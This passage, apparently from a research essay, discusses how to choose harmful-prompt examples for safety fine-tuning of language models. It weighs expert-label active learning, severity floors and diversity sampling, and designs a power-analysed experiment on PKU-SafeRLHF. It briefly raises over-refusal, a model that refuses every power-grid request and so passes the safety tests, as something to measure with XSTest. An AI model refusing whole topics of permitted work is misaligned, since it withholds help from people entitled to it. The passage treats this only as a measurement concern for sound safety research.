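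After five or six rounds, the experts had supplied 250 to 450 labels, a 200- to 400-fold reduction from the original training set's roughly 100,000 crowd labels. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts improved by 55% to 65%. King of Computer Media's *Google releases optimization method that can reduce the amount of data needed* (2025) reports that a smaller model did about as well with either set of labels, and that about 95% of the crowd labels marked ads as harmless. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to production systems, not these tests.

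The comparison changes both the labelers, from crowd workers to experts, and the selection method. Expert labels on a few hundred randomly chosen ads might have produced part of the improvement. But because 95% of ads are harmless, a random 400 would include only about 20 harmful ones. The published summaries don't separate mild violations from severe ones.

This approach looks more promising than a diversity rule for version two of the hundred-item example. If the model already labels the power grid request differently from an ordinary login request, the two form the kind of pair that experts would see. If it labels them the same, the method has no basis for selecting either. The method therefore depends on the first model detecting at least some severe cases, just as floors depend on a proxy.

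### An experiment that could answer the question

A direct test would apply severity floors and diversity rules separately and together, then measure harm at each severity level. A researcher could hide the severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, select items with each rule, and reveal the labels of only those items.

Each run could draw a new pool of 10,000 harmful prompts with the same 70%, 29% and 1% split as the running pool. A language model's severity estimates would define the strata, so the results would include realistic proxy errors. The experiment would compare 14 selection rules:

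- twelve combinations of three ways to divide the labels (no strata, a fifth of the labels reserved for items the proxy rates severe, or an even division between levels) and four ways to pick items (random, greedy k-center, k-DPP or facility location)
- cluster-proportional selection
- severity-weighted facility location.

Budgets of 150, 500 and 1,000 labels would cover the range in which Pham and colleagues saw the advantage of balanced topics appear and fade. The researcher could add the selected examples to the same 20,000 ordinary instructions in every run and pair every harmful prompt with a refusal. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite unsafe responses as refusals for about $0.70 per version of the dataset.

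The test set should have at least 500 prompts per severity level, with the levels checked by people and no near-copies of items in the pool. If a model answers 10% of severe prompts unsafely, the standard error of that rate is 1.3 percentage points with 500 prompts and 3 points with 100. The researcher should keep a few severe subtypes out of the pool and report their results separately, to show whether the training helps with harms that no one labelled.

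The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF may also differ in style, so some of the test prompts should be pairs like those in version two, where only the target of the request changes.

Over-refusal needs to be measured separately, because a model that refuses every request about a power grid would pass all the safety tests. Using XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, would make the results comparable with those of Pham and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who both used it. Increasing the number of harmless prompts to about 1,000 would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points if the model refuses 16% of them. These prompts should include harmless versions of the severe ones, to detect models that refuse whole topics.

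The number of runs matters as much as the choice of rules. If Pham and colleagues' intervals are 95% intervals from ten runs each, about ten runs per rule give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 in their harm score. Detecting half that difference with the same probability takes about 40 runs per rule. Twenty runs per rule seem a reasonable compromise, each with its own pool, selection and training seed. All the rules should use the same 20 pools, so that differences between pools don't hide differences between rules.

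Doing 20 runs for each of 14 rules at each of three budgets means training 840 models, about as many as Zheng and colleagues trained for their image experiments. A researcher with less computing power could start with safety classifiers, which are much smaller, or with only four rules at one budget: random sampling, k-center alone, a severe floor with random picks, and the same floor with k-center inside it.

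The researcher should name the main outcome before seeing any results, for example the share of unsafe answers to severe prompts. The central question is whether k-center lowers that share more within the floor than without it. Answering this takes about twice as many runs per rule as comparing two rules, because the estimate combines the noise from four groups of models instead of two. Since there are also twice as many rules to run, the total is about four times as many runs.
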